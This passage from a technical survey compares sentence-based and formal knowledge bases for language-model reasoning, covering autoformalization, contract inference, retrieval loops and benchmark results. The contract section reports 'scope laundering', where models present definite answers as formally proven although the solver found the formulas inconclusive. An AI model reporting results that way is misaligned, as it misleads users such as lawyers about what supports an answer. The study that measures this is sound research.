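Formal notation can also lose part of what a sentence expresses. A knowledge graph usually takes its relations from a fixed list of labels. Han and Lai (2026) argue in *From Symbolic to Natural-Language Relations* that such labels are often too coarse. In biomedical databases, "part of" may mean that something takes part in a process, falls within a period of time or depends on something else to function. Other graphs give "partner" and "spouse" the same label, although the two differ socially and legally.

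Coarse labels lead to wrong inferences as well as lost detail. A surgeon's hand is part of the surgeon, and the surgeon is part of a surgical team, but the hand is not part of the team. An engine that treats every "part of" link as transitive will infer that it is.

More labels would help with "part of", but Han and Lai doubt that they would be enough in general. Friendships vary in length, intensity and sense of obligation, and some relationships fall between categories. A numerical weight doesn't solve this, because it doesn't show how the relationships differ. Sources may also disagree about a relationship, especially in history, and a sentence can record both accounts.

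Open information extraction, an older family of methods, stored relations as phrases copied directly from text, such as "grew up in" or "worked for". The resulting graphs had so many wordings for the same relation that few applications used them. Language models handle varied wording better, but they cannot take in a whole large graph at once, so a program still has to find the relevant part. A small set of consistent labels makes that much easier.

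Han and Lai therefore propose a hybrid, in which each link has a general label and a description in ordinary language:

```
Ana —friend→ Ben
     "They served in the army together and now write about once a year."
```

A program can follow all the "friend" links quickly, and a language model can use the description when the details matter. If the descriptions show that a label covers two different relations, the owner of the graph can split the label without losing information. Han and Lai propose this as a set of design principles and report no experiments, so how well it works in practice is an open question.

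### Filling gaps or obeying the knowledge base

The most attractive claimed gain is that a language model can supply premises the knowledge base lacks, such as that armor is made of metal. Yang and colleagues therefore expect sentence-based systems to be less brittle, and they expect the knowledge base to make these systems easier to control.

These two gains conflict. Suppose a theater's inventory contains the sentence "the suit of armor in room 4 is a stage prop" and nothing about its material. A model that relies on memory may conclude that the prop conducts electricity. A system restricted to the inventory returns "unknown", which is the right answer here, but it would also fail on many easier questions.

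Deleting knowledge raises the same problem. In an expert system, a deleted rule can no longer contribute to any conclusion. If a hospital deletes an outdated dosage rule from a store of sentences, a model that fills gaps may still apply it, because the rule also appeared in its training text.

Existing systems differ in how much they rely on the model's own beliefs. Entailer accepts any premise that the model rates as true, while Creswell and Shanahan designed their system to use only the sentences it receives. Yang and colleagues describe TeachMe, an extension of Entailer that stores users' corrections to override the model's mistaken beliefs. This restores control only over beliefs that a user has noticed and corrected.

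A more general remedy is to let the model propose missing premises but mark them as assumptions. The system would then answer "yes, if the armor is made of metal", and the user could accept or reject the condition. This is less convenient, but the user can see which parts of the answer the knowledge base supports.

### Translating text for a solver

Autoformalization makes a strict separation of this kind possible, because a solver uses only the formulas it receives. The usual procedure has four steps:

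1. A language model receives the text, the question and a few worked examples, and writes a formal program.
2. A solver runs the program.
3. If the program does not run, the model receives the error message and tries to repair the code.
4. Ordinary code converts the solver's result into an answer.

Logic-LM (Pan et al., 2023) is the best-known early system of this type. LINC (Olausson et al., 2023) generates several translations and takes a majority vote over the solver's results.

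In *Draft-and-Prune*, Ni, Liang and colleagues (2026) compared systems that translate questions into formal notation. They tested them on AR-LSAT, a set of 230 logic puzzles from the American law school admission test. With OpenAI's GPT-4 as the translator, Logic-LM solved 19.6% of the puzzles. It solved 43.0% when it could switch to chain-of-thought reasoning after a failed translation, so more than half of its correct answers came from reasoning in ordinary language. On the simpler ProofWriter questions, LINC answered 98.3% correctly.

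A translation can fail in two ways. It may not run at all, or it may run and misrepresent the text. Both of these are bad translations of "things made of metal conduct electricity":

```
Conducts(X, electricity ⇐ MadeOf(X, metal)
MadeOf(X, metal) ⇐ Conducts(X, electricity)
```

The first line lacks a bracket, so the solver reports an error and the model can fix it. The second line reverses the rule and would let the solver prove that salt water is made of metal, but it runs without an error.

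Ni and colleagues measured both kinds of failure with GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model. They allowed one translation per puzzle and varied the number of repairs.

| Repairs allowed | Programs that ran | Correct answers among those | Correct answers overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87.8% | 41.1% | 36.1% |
| 1 | 96.5% | 41.4% | 40.0% |
| 2 | 97.4% | 46.9% | 45.7% |
| 3 | 97.8% | 37.3% | 36.5% |

Nearly all the programs eventually ran, but more than half of those that ran gave a wrong answer. The third repair lowered accuracy, perhaps partly by chance, since the test has only 230 puzzles. A repair can make a program run without making it more faithful to the text.

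Draft-and-Prune looks for programs that misrepresent the puzzle. The model first drafts a plan in ordinary language that lists the people or objects in the puzzle, the variables and how to translate each constraint. It then writes a program from the plan, and the system repeats the process up to 20 times with different plans. The solver tests every answer option against each program. The system discards a program if no option fits, because the program contradicts itself, or if several fit, because it is ambiguous. It then takes a majority vote among the remaining programs.

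With GPT-4 and 20 attempts per puzzle, this method solved 78.4% of the puzzles. Without discarding bad programs, it solved 45.1%, so that step produced most of the gain. But the check works only because each puzzle has exactly one correct option. An open question to a knowledge base comes with no list of options, and the number of valid answers may be unknown.

The check also misses some errors. The GPT-4 version failed 51 puzzles and had no usable program for 19 of them. On the other 32, which were 14% of the whole test, it returned a wrong answer backed by at least one program that had passed every check.

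The method helps strong models less. On the same puzzles with ten attempts each, it raised DeepSeek-R1's accuracy from 83.0% to 93.8%, but Kimi-K2.5, a model from early 2026, scored 95.7% with ordinary chain-of-thought reasoning and 95.4% with the solver. Ni and colleagues found errors in nine of the 230 published items, so even a perfect reasoner would score about 96%. The test can therefore no longer show which method is more accurate for the strongest models. For these models, the solver's remaining advantage is that anyone can rerun its deduction.

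### Choosing a vocabulary

Translating a whole knowledge base is harder than translating a puzzle, because all the formulas have to use the same vocabulary. Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization*, a survey of the field, use the sentence "Every student passed some exam" to show how many choices are open. First-order logic, the most common target language, extends Horn clauses with signs for "for every" (∀) and "there is" (∃), and uses → for "if … then". The survey gives three acceptable translations:

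```
1. ∀x (Student(x) → ∃y (Exam(y) ∧ Passed(x, y)))
2. ∀x (Student(x) → PassedSomeExam(x))
3. ∀x (Student(x) → ∃y ∃g (Exam(y) ∧ Grade(x, y, g) ∧ Sufficient(g)))
```

The second version cannot record which exam a student passed, and only the third can represent grades. The best choice depends on the other sentences in the collection and on future questions. A sentence-based system can avoid this choice by storing the sentence and interpreting it only when someone asks a question.

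A formula alone also does not specify what its symbols mean. If a programmer renames Student to P1 throughout, the solver will derive the same conclusions. Brunello and colleagues therefore define a complete translation as the formula together with its vocabulary, an explanation of each symbol and any background rules, but most research produces only the formula.

According to the survey, the strongest reasoning models translate well when they receive the vocabulary in advance. Very little research addresses how to build a vocabulary from a set of documents, and almost no pipelines reliably translate whole collections. Translations are also difficult to check, because a solver can detect that two formulas contradict each other but not that one of them misrepresents its source. Human experts make such mistakes too, and several studies found errors in FOLIO, a widely used benchmark whose formulas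 experts wrote.

The choice of formal language matters as well. Beiser, Penz and Musliu (2025), in *Intermediate Languages Matter*, had seven language models translate the same simple reasoning problems into four notations. The average share of correct answers was:

- 45.8% for Pyke, a rule language for Python
- 53.9% for answer set programming, a relative of Prolog
- 60.4% for first-order logic in the notation of NLTK, a Python toolkit
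- 65.3% for first-order logic in a more conventional notation

The last two express the same logic and use the same theorem prover, so they differ only in how the formulas are written. That gap is within the margin of error, but others are not. Llama-8B, a small model from Meta, averaged 7% with answer set programming and 55% with the NLTK notation. Beiser and colleagues suspect that models do better in languages that were common in their training data.

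Formulas helped some small models a great deal. GPT-4o-mini's best result rose from 84% with chain-of-thought reasoning to 100% with first-order logic. DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model, already reached 99.8% on these easy problems with chain-of-thought reasoning. A builder who chooses formulas therefore also has to find a notation that suits the model, whereas every language model has already been trained extensively on ordinary sentences.

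### Unstated assumptions in contracts

Legal text is a hard case for both designs, because readers of contracts constantly add premises of their own. Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026), in *Know Your Limits*, studied this with ContractNLI, a data set that draws on 607 real nondisclosure agreements. Each example pairs a passage P from a contract with a statement H. The original labels reflect how a sensible reader would interpret the contract, so Wang and colleagues relabeled 400 examples by a strict standard:

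- P entails H if P and not-H cannot both be true.
- P contradicts H if P and H cannot both be true.
- All other cases are neutral.

Under this standard, 89 examples moved to neutral and only 18 moved out of it. In one example, the contract allows the recipient to use information "solely for the purpose for which it was disclosed", and the statement is that the recipient may not use it for any purpose other than those stated in the agreement. Most readers would accept the statement, but it follows only if the agreement states the purpose of the disclosure.

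The team extended the set to 610 examples and tested five language models in three ways. In the first, the model read the contract and chose a label. In the second, it translated the contract into formulas and judged the formulas itself. In the third, the solver Z3 ran the formulas. A system that always chose the most common label would get 48% right.

| Model | Model reads the contract | Model judges the formulas | Solver runs the formulas | Unusable code |
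|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.1% | 83.0% | 74.5% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68.4% | 64.2% | 45.3% | 23.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.0% | 65.3% | 60.3% | 6.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 65.1% | 69.1% | 48.3% | 15.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.9% | 58.6% | 42.1% | 28.7% |

In every row, the model did better than the solver on the formulas. Some of the difference comes from code that never produced a result. Leaving those cases out raises the solver's score to about 59% for DeepSeek, 64% for GPT-OSS, 57% for Qwen and 59% for Llama, which closes most of the gap for each of these except Qwen. The result for Claude is uncertain because its solver errors, which the study also lists by type, add up to only 12% of the examples. That would put the solver at 88%, ahead of the model. For DeepSeek and GPT-OSS, reading the contract directly worked best, so the formulas brought no gain in accuracy.

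The methods differ in how they handle a missing premise. When the models read the contract directly, they treated a neutral statement as entailed in 12% to 30% of all examples, depending on the model, compared with 1% to 13% when the solver ran the formulas. The solver made the opposite mistake more often. With DeepSeek's formulas, for instance, it returned "neutral" for 21.5% of all examples although the contract entailed the statement, typically because the translation had left out a connecting premise. A model that judged the same formulas could add this premise without stating it.

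That helps the score but makes the answer misleading. Wang and colleagues call it scope laundering when the model reports a definite result as if it came from the formulas, but the solver finds the formulas inconclusive. The rate ranged from 15.3% for GPT-OSS to 52.5% for Qwen, or 28.6% for Qwen excluding unusable code. A lawyer who received such an answer would think a formal proof supported it.

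Translation can also add premises that have no basis in the text. When one contract required the parties to return materials on request, the model added formulas about permissions and about obligations that outlast the contract, and the solver then reasoned correctly from those formulas.

People also disagree about which premises a reader may add. The two annotators, both trained in formal reasoning, agreed on 81% of the labels. One passage covers information "regardless of the way or form in which it is disclosed or recorded". The study labels the statement that this may include spoken information as neutral, but many lawyers would probably count speech as a way of disclosing something.

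Wang and colleagues suggest that the solver should calculate the smallest set of extra premises that would change its answer from neutral to definite. A lawyer would then decide whether to accept them. This would combine the two gains that otherwise conflict, since the system could suggest missing premises without assuming they are true. The team has not yet built it.

### Formal rules from retrieved passages

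Formulas in a knowledge base must also work for questions that nobody has asked yet. To handle this, Gann and Gertz's NeSy-RAG uses a language model to translate one passage at a time into a Prolog program, which it stores with the passage so that each rule has a known source. The model also writes simple yes-or-no rules that summarize what the program can decide, such as whether the user can claim a certain benefit. For each question, the system uses embeddings to find the most relevant of these rules, and a language model combines them into a query. Prolog executes the rules exactly, although the search for them is approximate.

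One passage from a British government website explains that people who don't claim marriage allowance may be able to claim married couple's allowance if they or their partner were born before 6 April 1935. With the names shortened, ¬ for "not" and ∨ for "or", the program contains these rules:

```
eligible      ⇐ ¬claims_marriage_allowance ∧ born_before_1935
not_eligible  ⇐ claims_marriage_allowance ∨ ¬born_before_1935
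```

The first rule turns "may be able to claim" into plain eligibility. The second is not in the passage, which says when people may claim but does not exclude everyone else. It comes from Gann and Gertz's prompt, which requires a negative version of every rule. The result may well be right here, but if a passage described only one of several ways to qualify for a benefit, the same procedure would produce a rule that excludes people who qualify in another way.

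Formal rules have a clear advantage when information is missing. If Prolog needs a fact about the user, the system asks for it. If the user doesn't know, the system runs the query twice, once with the fact true and once with it false. If both runs give the same result, the system returns it. Otherwise, it reports that it needs more information.

Gann and Gertz tested this on 8,276 examples from ShARC, a set of questions about government rules. Each system received the relevant passage and two random ones, and could ask a simulated user for details. It had to answer yes or no, or report that the passages were irrelevant or that it needed more information.

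| System | Language model | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| NeSy-RAG | gpt-oss-20b | 61.1% |
| Plain retrieval with follow-up questions | gpt-oss-20b | 42.8% |
| Plain retrieval with follow-up questions | gpt-5-mini | 53.7% |
| Right passage and all user details supplied | gpt-oss-20b | 64.1% |
| Right passage and all user details supplied | gpt-5-mini | 69.9% |

With the same model, the formal rules raised accuracy by more than 18 points over plain retrieval. A stronger model without formal rules made up more than half of that difference, but Gann and Gertz did not test NeSy-RAG with the stronger model. Plain retrieval did badly partly because it often classified the right passage as irrelevant, a problem that has little to do with how a system represents rules.

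NeSy-RAG's clearest gain was in recognizing missing information. It did so in 61% of the cases where that was the right response, compared with 19% for plain retrieval with the same model. Without formal rules, the model reached only 23% even when given all the available details. But NeSy-RAG was also too cautious, asking for more information in 31% of the cases where the answer was yes, because its programs often required facts that the passage did not.

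### The objection that sentences are too coarse

The case for sentences assumes that language models work best with ordinary language, which Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) dispute in *Shaping Schema via Language Representation as the Next Frontier for LLM Intelligence*. They regard natural language as a bottleneck because it is ambiguous and conveys only a small part of what a task involves. They estimate that a numerical weather model contains about 10¹⁴ bits of information, and a forecast in words about 100.

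In a test of how much notation matters, Qwen3-32B, a Chinese open model, answered 100 questions about randomly generated logic circuits. Each question was how many outputs would change if one input flipped. The same questions appeared in 15 notations, and the model had to answer them without a solver.

Boolean expressions, which define each gate by a formula such as G1 = AND(A, B), led to correct answers 100% of the time. Ordinary sentences reached 88.75% and needed almost four times as many prompt tokens. But sentences ranked sixth of the 15 formats, and several formal notations did far worse. A list of constraints reached 21.25%, and Petri nets, a notation for systems that change state, reached 13.75%.

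This experiment supports a narrower conclusion than the one Yang, Liu and colleagues draw. A notation helped when its order matched the order in which the model had to compute, as in the Boolean expressions, where each gate builds on earlier ones. Formality alone did not help. The task also favors formulas because a circuit can be described completely and exactly, unlike a friendship or a clause about "reasonable efforts". The experiment is a good reason for a knowledge base to store circuits, tables and calculations in their own notations instead of in sentences.

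### When to use which

Formulas work better than sentences when experts agree on what the terms mean, the vocabulary changes slowly and many questions will use the same rules, as with eligibility thresholds, timetables and product configurations. They are also better when the system must stop if a fact is missing, or when a problem involves a long chain of exact steps or a search through many combinations. A solver needs very little compute for each step, while a sentence-based system usually has to call a language model. But somebody has to check the translation into formulas against the text, which is worth the effort only for rules that people use often or that could do serious harm.

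Sentences work better than formal notation for large, varied and changing collections, such as research notes, case histories or encyclopedia articles, where nobody can foresee the questions. They also suit knowledge whose exceptions and context matter, and they work well when users can read the supporting sentences and judge the answer. Sentences are also enough when the aim is only to find information. Vogt argues that in scientific databases, full logical modeling often makes contributing harder without giving readers anything they need.

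Many organizations have some knowledge that suits formulas and some that suits sentences. A benefits office, for example, could keep its age limits as formulas and its guidance on hardship cases as sentences. Vogt proposes storing each statement as text first and adding more formal versions when someone needs them, with links between all the versions so that a reader could trace a formula back to its sentence. Vogt describes this architecture but does not test it, and anyone who builds it will have to keep the versions consistent. If somebody edits a sentence, the formula derived from it may become wrong, and the solver will continue to use it.

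## Finding the next fact

A stored fact, whether a sentence or a formula, is useful only if the program can find it. This is easy with a small store such as the open book behind the armor question, which has 1,326 facts. A current language model could take in all of them at once. Larger collections range from about 100,000 web documents to six million Wikipedia articles, so the model receives only what a retriever selects.

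### Bridge facts

*Retrieval as Reasoning* (Ming, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a single search fails. The question is which of two films, *The Gamecock* or *Monster A Go-Go*, has the older director. An embedding-based retriever searched 3,440 passages and returned the pages on the two films and three irrelevant pages, including one on *The Capture of Bigfoot*. It did not return the directors' biographies, which contain the birth dates needed to answer the question. The language model had to guess from the film descriptions and wrongly chose *The Gamecock*.

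The birth dates are bridge facts. They share little wording with the question, and a program can find them only after an earlier step, in this case learning the directors' names. Returning more passages per search would help in a collection this small, but in one with thousands of directors' biographies, nothing in the question distinguishes the right ones from the rest.

Other questions omit a word that would help find the useful document. *A Survey of Reasoning-Intensive Retrieval* (Wei, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of whether boiled seawater is drinkable. The useful document describes what happens to dissolved salt when water boils, but the question does not mention salt. A language model can supply that word from its own knowledge and search for it immediately. It can also break a question into simpler ones before searching. For the question about the two films, however,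 it can only get as far as "who directed *The Gamecock*?" before it has to search, because the next question must include the director's name.

### From one result to the next query

Ming and colleagues' own system answered the film question in these steps:

1. It searched for both film titles and found the two film pages.
2. The pages named Pasquale Festa Campanile as the director of *The Gamecock*, and Bill Rebane and Herschell Gordon Lewis as the directors of *Monster A Go-Go*.
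3. It looked up the directors' biographies. Lewis was born on 15 June 1926 and Campanile on 28 July 1927.
4. Lewis is older, so the answer is *Monster A Go-Go*.

In step 3, the system followed links between pages that a language model had prepared in advance (see the next section). In an ordinary collection, the program would put the directors' names into a new query, which is easy because a biography contains its subject's name.

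*SoK* (Mishra, Niroula and colleagues, 2026), which organizes research on such systems, describes this process as a series of decisions. At each step the model receives the state, which contains everything gathered so far, and chooses whether to search, reason, use another tool or stop. If it searches, it also writes the query. The program adds the result to the state, as in the retrieve-and-reason loop.

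### Searching on a fixed schedule

Early methods fixed most of these decisions in advance. IRCoT (Trivedi et al., 2023) searches after every sentence of the model's reasoning and uses that sentence as the query. If the model writes "Pasquale Festa Campanile directed *The Gamecock*", the next search is likely to return Campanile's biography.

Iter-RetGen, which Shao, Gong and colleagues (2023) presented in *Enhancing Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models with Iterative Retrieval-Generation Synergy*, lets the model draft a complete answer first and then searches with the draft. Let q be the question, y_t the draft from round t, M the language model and D(…) the five paragraphs that best match a query:

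y_t = M(D(y_{t−1} + q), q)

The plus sign joins the two texts. In the first round there is no draft, so the program searches with the question alone. Even a wrong draft can help. If the first draft names the right directors but gives made-up birth dates, the search can use the names to find their biographies, and the model can correct the dates in the second round.

Shao and colleagues tested how extra rounds of search affect accuracy, using a 2022 model from OpenAI. On HotpotQA, the model answered 50.0% of questions correctly without searching, 65.5% after one round and 71.2% after two. Accuracy peaked at 73.4% after four rounds. On two-step questions from MuSiQue, a harder set, it rose from 38.1% to 41.0% in the second round and never went higher. Current models would do far better than this one without any search, but the experiment illustrates how quickly extra rounds can stop helping.

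### Searching when it is likely to help

Searching on a fixed schedule wastes searches on things the model already has right. FLARE, another 2023 method, has the model draft its next sentence and searches only if the model assigned low probabilities to some of the words. This requires access to those probabilities, which many commercial models don't provide. Search-R1, from 2025, instead uses reinforcement learning to teach the model when to pause its reasoning and issue a query. Reinforcement learning rewards good outcomes, which makes the behavior that led to them more likely.

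Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* that a training reward for the final answer does not show which of several searches was useful. Newer methods therefore also reward individual searches, for example by how much information each one adds.

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When to Retrieve During Reasoning*, studied the problem for reasoning models, which write 12,000 to 25,000 tokens of reasoning on a question. Searching after every sentence is too slow at that length. Their system, REALM-Retrieve, divides the reasoning into steps of about 127 tokens and calculates an uncertainty score for each one from three signals:

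- the model's own rating of its confidence, from 0 to 100
- how well the collection covers the names mentioned in the step
- whether three alternative continuations of the reasoning agree

A small trained network uses the score and the record of earlier searches to decide whether to search, and a second network writes the query. The training reward is the quality of the answer minus a penalty for each search and for the time it takes.

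The next table gives results on MuSiQue questions that take two to four steps. F1 measures the word overlap between an answer and the reference answer, on a scale of 0 to 100. The two models are versions of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model from 2025.

| Method | F1, 32 billion weights | Searches per question | F1, 671 billion weights | Searches per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 48.7 | 0 | 55.9 | 0 |
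| One search at the start | 59.4 | 1.0 | 66.2 | 1.0 |
| FLARE | 62.3 | 2.8 | – | – |
| IRCoT | 65.4 | 3.4 | 71.8 | 3.6 |
| Search-R1 | 66.8 | 2.4 | 73.4 | 2.6 |
| REALM-Retrieve | 71.2 | 1.8 | 77.8 | 1.9 |

REALM-Retrieve scored highest, with the fewest searches of any method that searches repeatedly. When Guo and colleagues replaced its uncertainty score with random numbers, the smaller model searched just as often, but its F1 fell to 62.7, below IRCoT's. Most of the advantage therefore came from when it searched. REALM-Retrieve's lead over IRCoT grew from 3.2 points on two-step questions to 8.4 on four-step questions. Guo and colleagues attribute 41% of the improvement over fixed schedules to searches made when the reasoning had stalled on a bridge fact.

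Some of REALM-Retrieve's lead comes from training on the same kind of question it was tested on. A version trained on HotpotQA instead scored 68.9 on MuSiQue, only 2.1 points above Search-R1.

### What a single embedding can return

All of these methods assume that a good query retrieves the right text. *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* (Weller, Boratko and colleagues, 2025) proves a limit on this for retrievers that represent each query and each document as a single embedding.

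A small example shows the cause. Suppose each embedding has only two numbers, so that documents and queries are points on a circle, and the retriever returns the two documents closest to the query. If four documents lie at north, east, south and west, a query at northeast returns north and east. No query returns north and south together, because east or west is always closer than one of them. Moving the documents doesn't help, because the top two are always neighbors on the circle, and four documents form six pairs but only four pairs of neighbors. With three numbers per embedding, the documents can sit at the corners of a triangular pyramid, and a query halfway between any two returns that pair.

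The general statement uses documents v₁ to v_n and queries u, all of them arrows of length 1 in d dimensions, where d is the count of numbers in an embedding. A set S of k documents is retrievable with margin γ if some query u scores every document in S at least 2γ higher than every document outside it:

min over i in S of (u · v_i) ≥ max over j outside S of (u · v_j) + 2γ

If every possible set of k documents is retrievable with margin γ, then

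C(n, k) ≤ (1 + 1/γ)^d, and therefore d ≥ log C(n, k) / log(1 + 1/γ)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k documents from n. The proof uses the fact that two different sets need queries at least 2γ apart, because for some documents i and j, one query must score i above j by at least 2γ and the other must score j above i by at least 2γ. Only a limited number of points on a sphere can be that far from each other. If there are more sets than points, at least one set has no query that returns it with that margin.

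With a margin of γ = 0.1, which Weller and colleagues consider typical, and a million documents, embeddings need at least 12 dimensions for sets of two documents, 425 for sets of 100 and 3,296 for sets of 1,000. The largest embeddings in research have about 4,096 dimensions, and web search often uses fewer than 1,000. Without the margin, about 2k dimensions are enough for sets of k documents, regardless of the total number, but the differences between scores can become too small for a computer to represent.

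To test real retrievers, the team built LIMIT, a collection of 50,000 short documents, each listing things a person likes. The 1,000 queries have the form "Who likes apples?", and exactly two documents answer each one. The correct pairs all come from the same 46 documents and cover almost every possible pairing of them. The table shows the percentage of the correct documents that appear in the first 2, 10 and 100 results.

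| Retriever | How it represents a text | Top 2 | Top 10 | Top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promptriever | one embedding, 4,096 dimensions | 3.0 | 6.8 | 18.9 |
| Gemini Embeddings | one embedding, 3,072 dimensions | 1.6 | 3.5 | 10.0 |
| Qwen3 Embedding | one embedding, 4,096 dimensions | 0.8 | 1.8 | 4.8 |
| GTE-ModernColBERT | one embedding for each token | 23.1 | 34.6 | 54.8 |
| BM25 | weighted counts of its words | 85.7 | 90.4 | 93.6 |

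These low scores more likely come from how the models learn to turn text into embeddings than from the limit in the theorem. For pairs from 50,000 documents, the theorem requires only 9 dimensions, and 12 were enough for the 46 relevant documents when a computer could place the embeddings freely. The tested models have at least 1,024. Further training on similar examples raised one model's top-10 score to only 2.8%, whereas training on the test questions themselves raised it to nearly 100%. This suggests that the model's embeddings could represent the answers, but that it had not learned a general way to produce such embeddings from text.

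Older word-matching methods like BM25 solve only part of the problem. When the team replaced the items in the documents with synonyms, such as "spectacles" for "glasses", BM25's score fell by more than 89% and that of Qwen3 Embedding by about 39%. Many systems therefore combine both kinds of search. A language model that reads the candidates directly does even better. Gemini 2.5 Pro received the 46 relevant documents and all 1,000 queries in one prompt and answered every query correctly, but no model could read millions of documents for every question. *Beyond Semantic Similarity* (2026) instead gives an agent ordinary command-line tools to search the files in a collection of 100,195 documents, without an embedding index.

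The proof does not cover retrievers with several embeddings per text, or cases where a few mistakes are acceptable. It also does not show which sets will fail. Interleaved search also makes retrieval easier for each embedding. For the film question, it can find the two film pages and the biographies separately, while a single search would have to return them all together.

### Wrong turns

When a loop writes its own queries, an error in one search can also carry into the next. Suppose the first search finds a different film called *The Gamecock*. The next query then contains the wrong director's name, and the search returns that director's real biography and birth date. Every premise comes from the collection and every inference is valid, so a verifier that checks only the reasoning steps would accept the answer. The system would need to check that each page is about the right film or person,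 as Certify does.

IRCoT is vulnerable to early mistakes because it builds each sentence on the earlier ones and never revises them. Iter-RetGen writes a new answer in every round, using only the latest passages, and always includes the original question in its query. This gives the model a chance to drop an early mistake, although a wrong draft still influences which passages are retrieved next.

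Searching more does not always expose a mistake either. In one of Guo and colleagues' examples, the task is to name the director of the Best Picture winner from the year the Berlin Wall fell. The model recalls that the wall fell in 1989 and names *Driving Miss Daisy* as the winner. It then searches twice, once to verify and once to find the director. But *Driving Miss Daisy*, a 1989 film, won at the March 1990 ceremony, while *Rain Man* won at the 1989 ceremony. Either reading of the question is defensible, but the model settles on one without mentioning the other, and its later query depends on that choice.

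A search can also introduce an error. Guo and colleagues found that 31% of the failures involving harmful searches occurred while the model was still exploring how to approach the question, and 18% occurred when the retrieved text contradicted sound reasoning.

### When to stop

Some systems run a fixed number of rounds instead of deciding when to stop. *Hybrid-IR* (Wan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this for medical questions. In each round, a language model identifies what is still missing, writes new sub-questions and searches for their answers. The method improved the average accuracy of two language models by up to 10 percentage points, but it always runs every round, even if the evidence was complete after the first.

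No fixed number of searches is right, because the number needed depends on what the pages contain. In the film question, the program can stop after looking up Lewis and Campanile, without finding Rebane's birth date. Lewis is older than Campanile, so *Monster A Go-Go* has the oldest of the three directors whatever Rebane's age. If Lewis had been younger, those two searches would not have been enough.

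Ming and colleagues let the model judge whether it has enough evidence, but the program stops after 15 tool calls or three searches in a row that find nothing. Tang and colleagues note that any such stopping rule can end the search one round too soon. Stopping too late takes more time and money and fills the model's input with irrelevant passages. In Guo and colleagues' tests, 12% of cases involved failed searches, which made the reasoning 8% longer.

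Training can penalize each search, as the reward for REALM-Retrieve does. A larger penalty makes the system stop searching sooner. A penalty that suits trivia questions may be far too high for legal or medical questions, where missing a document does more harm than running an extra search.

### Missing facts

The decision is hardest when the collection doesn't contain the fact. A Horn-clause engine can confirm that a particular formula is missing by checking every stored fact and rule, but a retriever always returns the closest passages, however distant they are, as it did with *The Capture of Bigfoot*. If none of them is useful, the fact may be absent, or the query may have used the wrong words. NELLIE's most common failure, finding no proof of a correct answer, has the same ambiguity.

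A program can try different wordings and combine word matching with embeddings, because the two methods tend to miss different things. Each failed search makes it more likely that the fact is missing but does not prove it. A cautious system would then report the missing fact, as Certify does, instead of filling it in from the model's weights.

### Agents on a fixed collection

When agents are tested on the open web, it is hard to tell how much of a score comes from the agent and how much from its search engine, and the web changes between tests. BrowseComp-Plus solves both problems by giving every agent the same 100,195 web documents. Its 830 questions come from BrowseComp, an OpenAI test of facts that take persistent browsing to find. People checked which documents contain the evidence, and the collection also includes documents that look relevant but are not.

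*Self-Evolving Search Index* (2026) describes the test's official measures. A language model judges whether each answer is correct. Evidence recall is the share of the marked documents that the agent retrieved at any point. The measures also include the number of searches and how closely the agent's stated confidence matches its accuracy.

The table shows results from January 2026, as listed on Wizwand's *Web-based Question Answering on BrowseComp-plus*. Tongyi DeepResearch is a smaller open model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

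| Agent | Retriever | Correct answers | Evidence recall | Searches per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Mixedbread Search | 78.4% | 48.9% | 44.7 |
| GPT-5 | Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 71.7% | 79.0% | 21.7 |
| GPT-5 | BM25 | 57.6% | 61.7% | 23.2 |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | FABLE | 66.6% | 76.6% | 21.7 |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 44.5% | 62.3% | 30.3 |

Changing only the retriever raised GPT-5's accuracy by up to 21 points and Tongyi DeepResearch's by 22. With the better retriever, Tongyi DeepResearch, the smaller model, was more accurate than GPT-5 with BM25. Finding the documents is therefore still a large part of the difficulty, even for agents that can search without limit.

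The first row is puzzling because the most accurate combination found the smallest share of the marked evidence. It may have found other documents that contain the answers, or GPT-5 may have guessed correctly from partial evidence and its own memory. Accuracy alone does not show whether the answers were grounded in the retrieved documents.

A good retriever cannot compensate for a weak agent, however. The benchmark's paper, *BrowseComp-Plus* (2026), reports 55.9% accuracy for GPT-5 with BM25 but only 3.86% for Search-R1 with the same retriever. *CAFE* (2026) trained a model with 7 billion weights to search, which raised the share of questions it answered exactly right from 4.4% to 7.7%. The skills such small models learn on questions of two to four steps evidently do not carry over well to much longer searches.

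GPT-5 dates from 2025, so its results probably understate what current agents can do. On the original BrowseComp, where agents search the open web, Steel.dev listed Claude Opus 5 at 90.8% in July 2026. That score is not directly comparable with those in the table, because the run allowed 10 million tokens per question and the agent could use different sources.

Researchers have also begun to use larger fixed collections. *CORE* (2026) tests agents on 232 questions over 6,083,989 Wikipedia articles. The test marks 388 matches between a question and an article, so an agent has to find fewer than two articles per question on average.

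## Knowledge bases that language models write and maintain

People wrote most of the collections searched by the systems described so far, such as WorldTree's science sentences and Wikipedia's articles. A language model can also write a knowledge base. It does this on a small scale in the retrieve-and-reason loop, where the program adds each conclusion to the state, but the program usually discards that state after answering the question. Some newer systems keep what users or models add and use it to answer later questions.

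### Corrections from users

*Towards Teachable Reasoning Systems* (Dalvi Mishra, Tafjord and Clark, 2022) presents TeachMe, a system built on Entailer. Entailer relies on the model's own beliefs, so a false belief produces the same mistake every time. TeachMe shows users its proof, lets them reject a premise or add a missing one, and saves these corrections as English sentences.

In the dialog about the magnet and the penny, the user adds that a penny is made of copper and then rejects the premise that a magnet can attract copper. The store now contains the sentence "A magnet cannot attract copper". When somebody later asks about a copper pan, the program finds that sentence and the model answers correctly. For each new question, a word-matching search returns up to five stored sentences. The program adds them to the model's input and has the model write one proof that starts with each sentence.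 The highest-scoring proof determines the answer, so the model can still answer from a false belief even when the store contains a correction.

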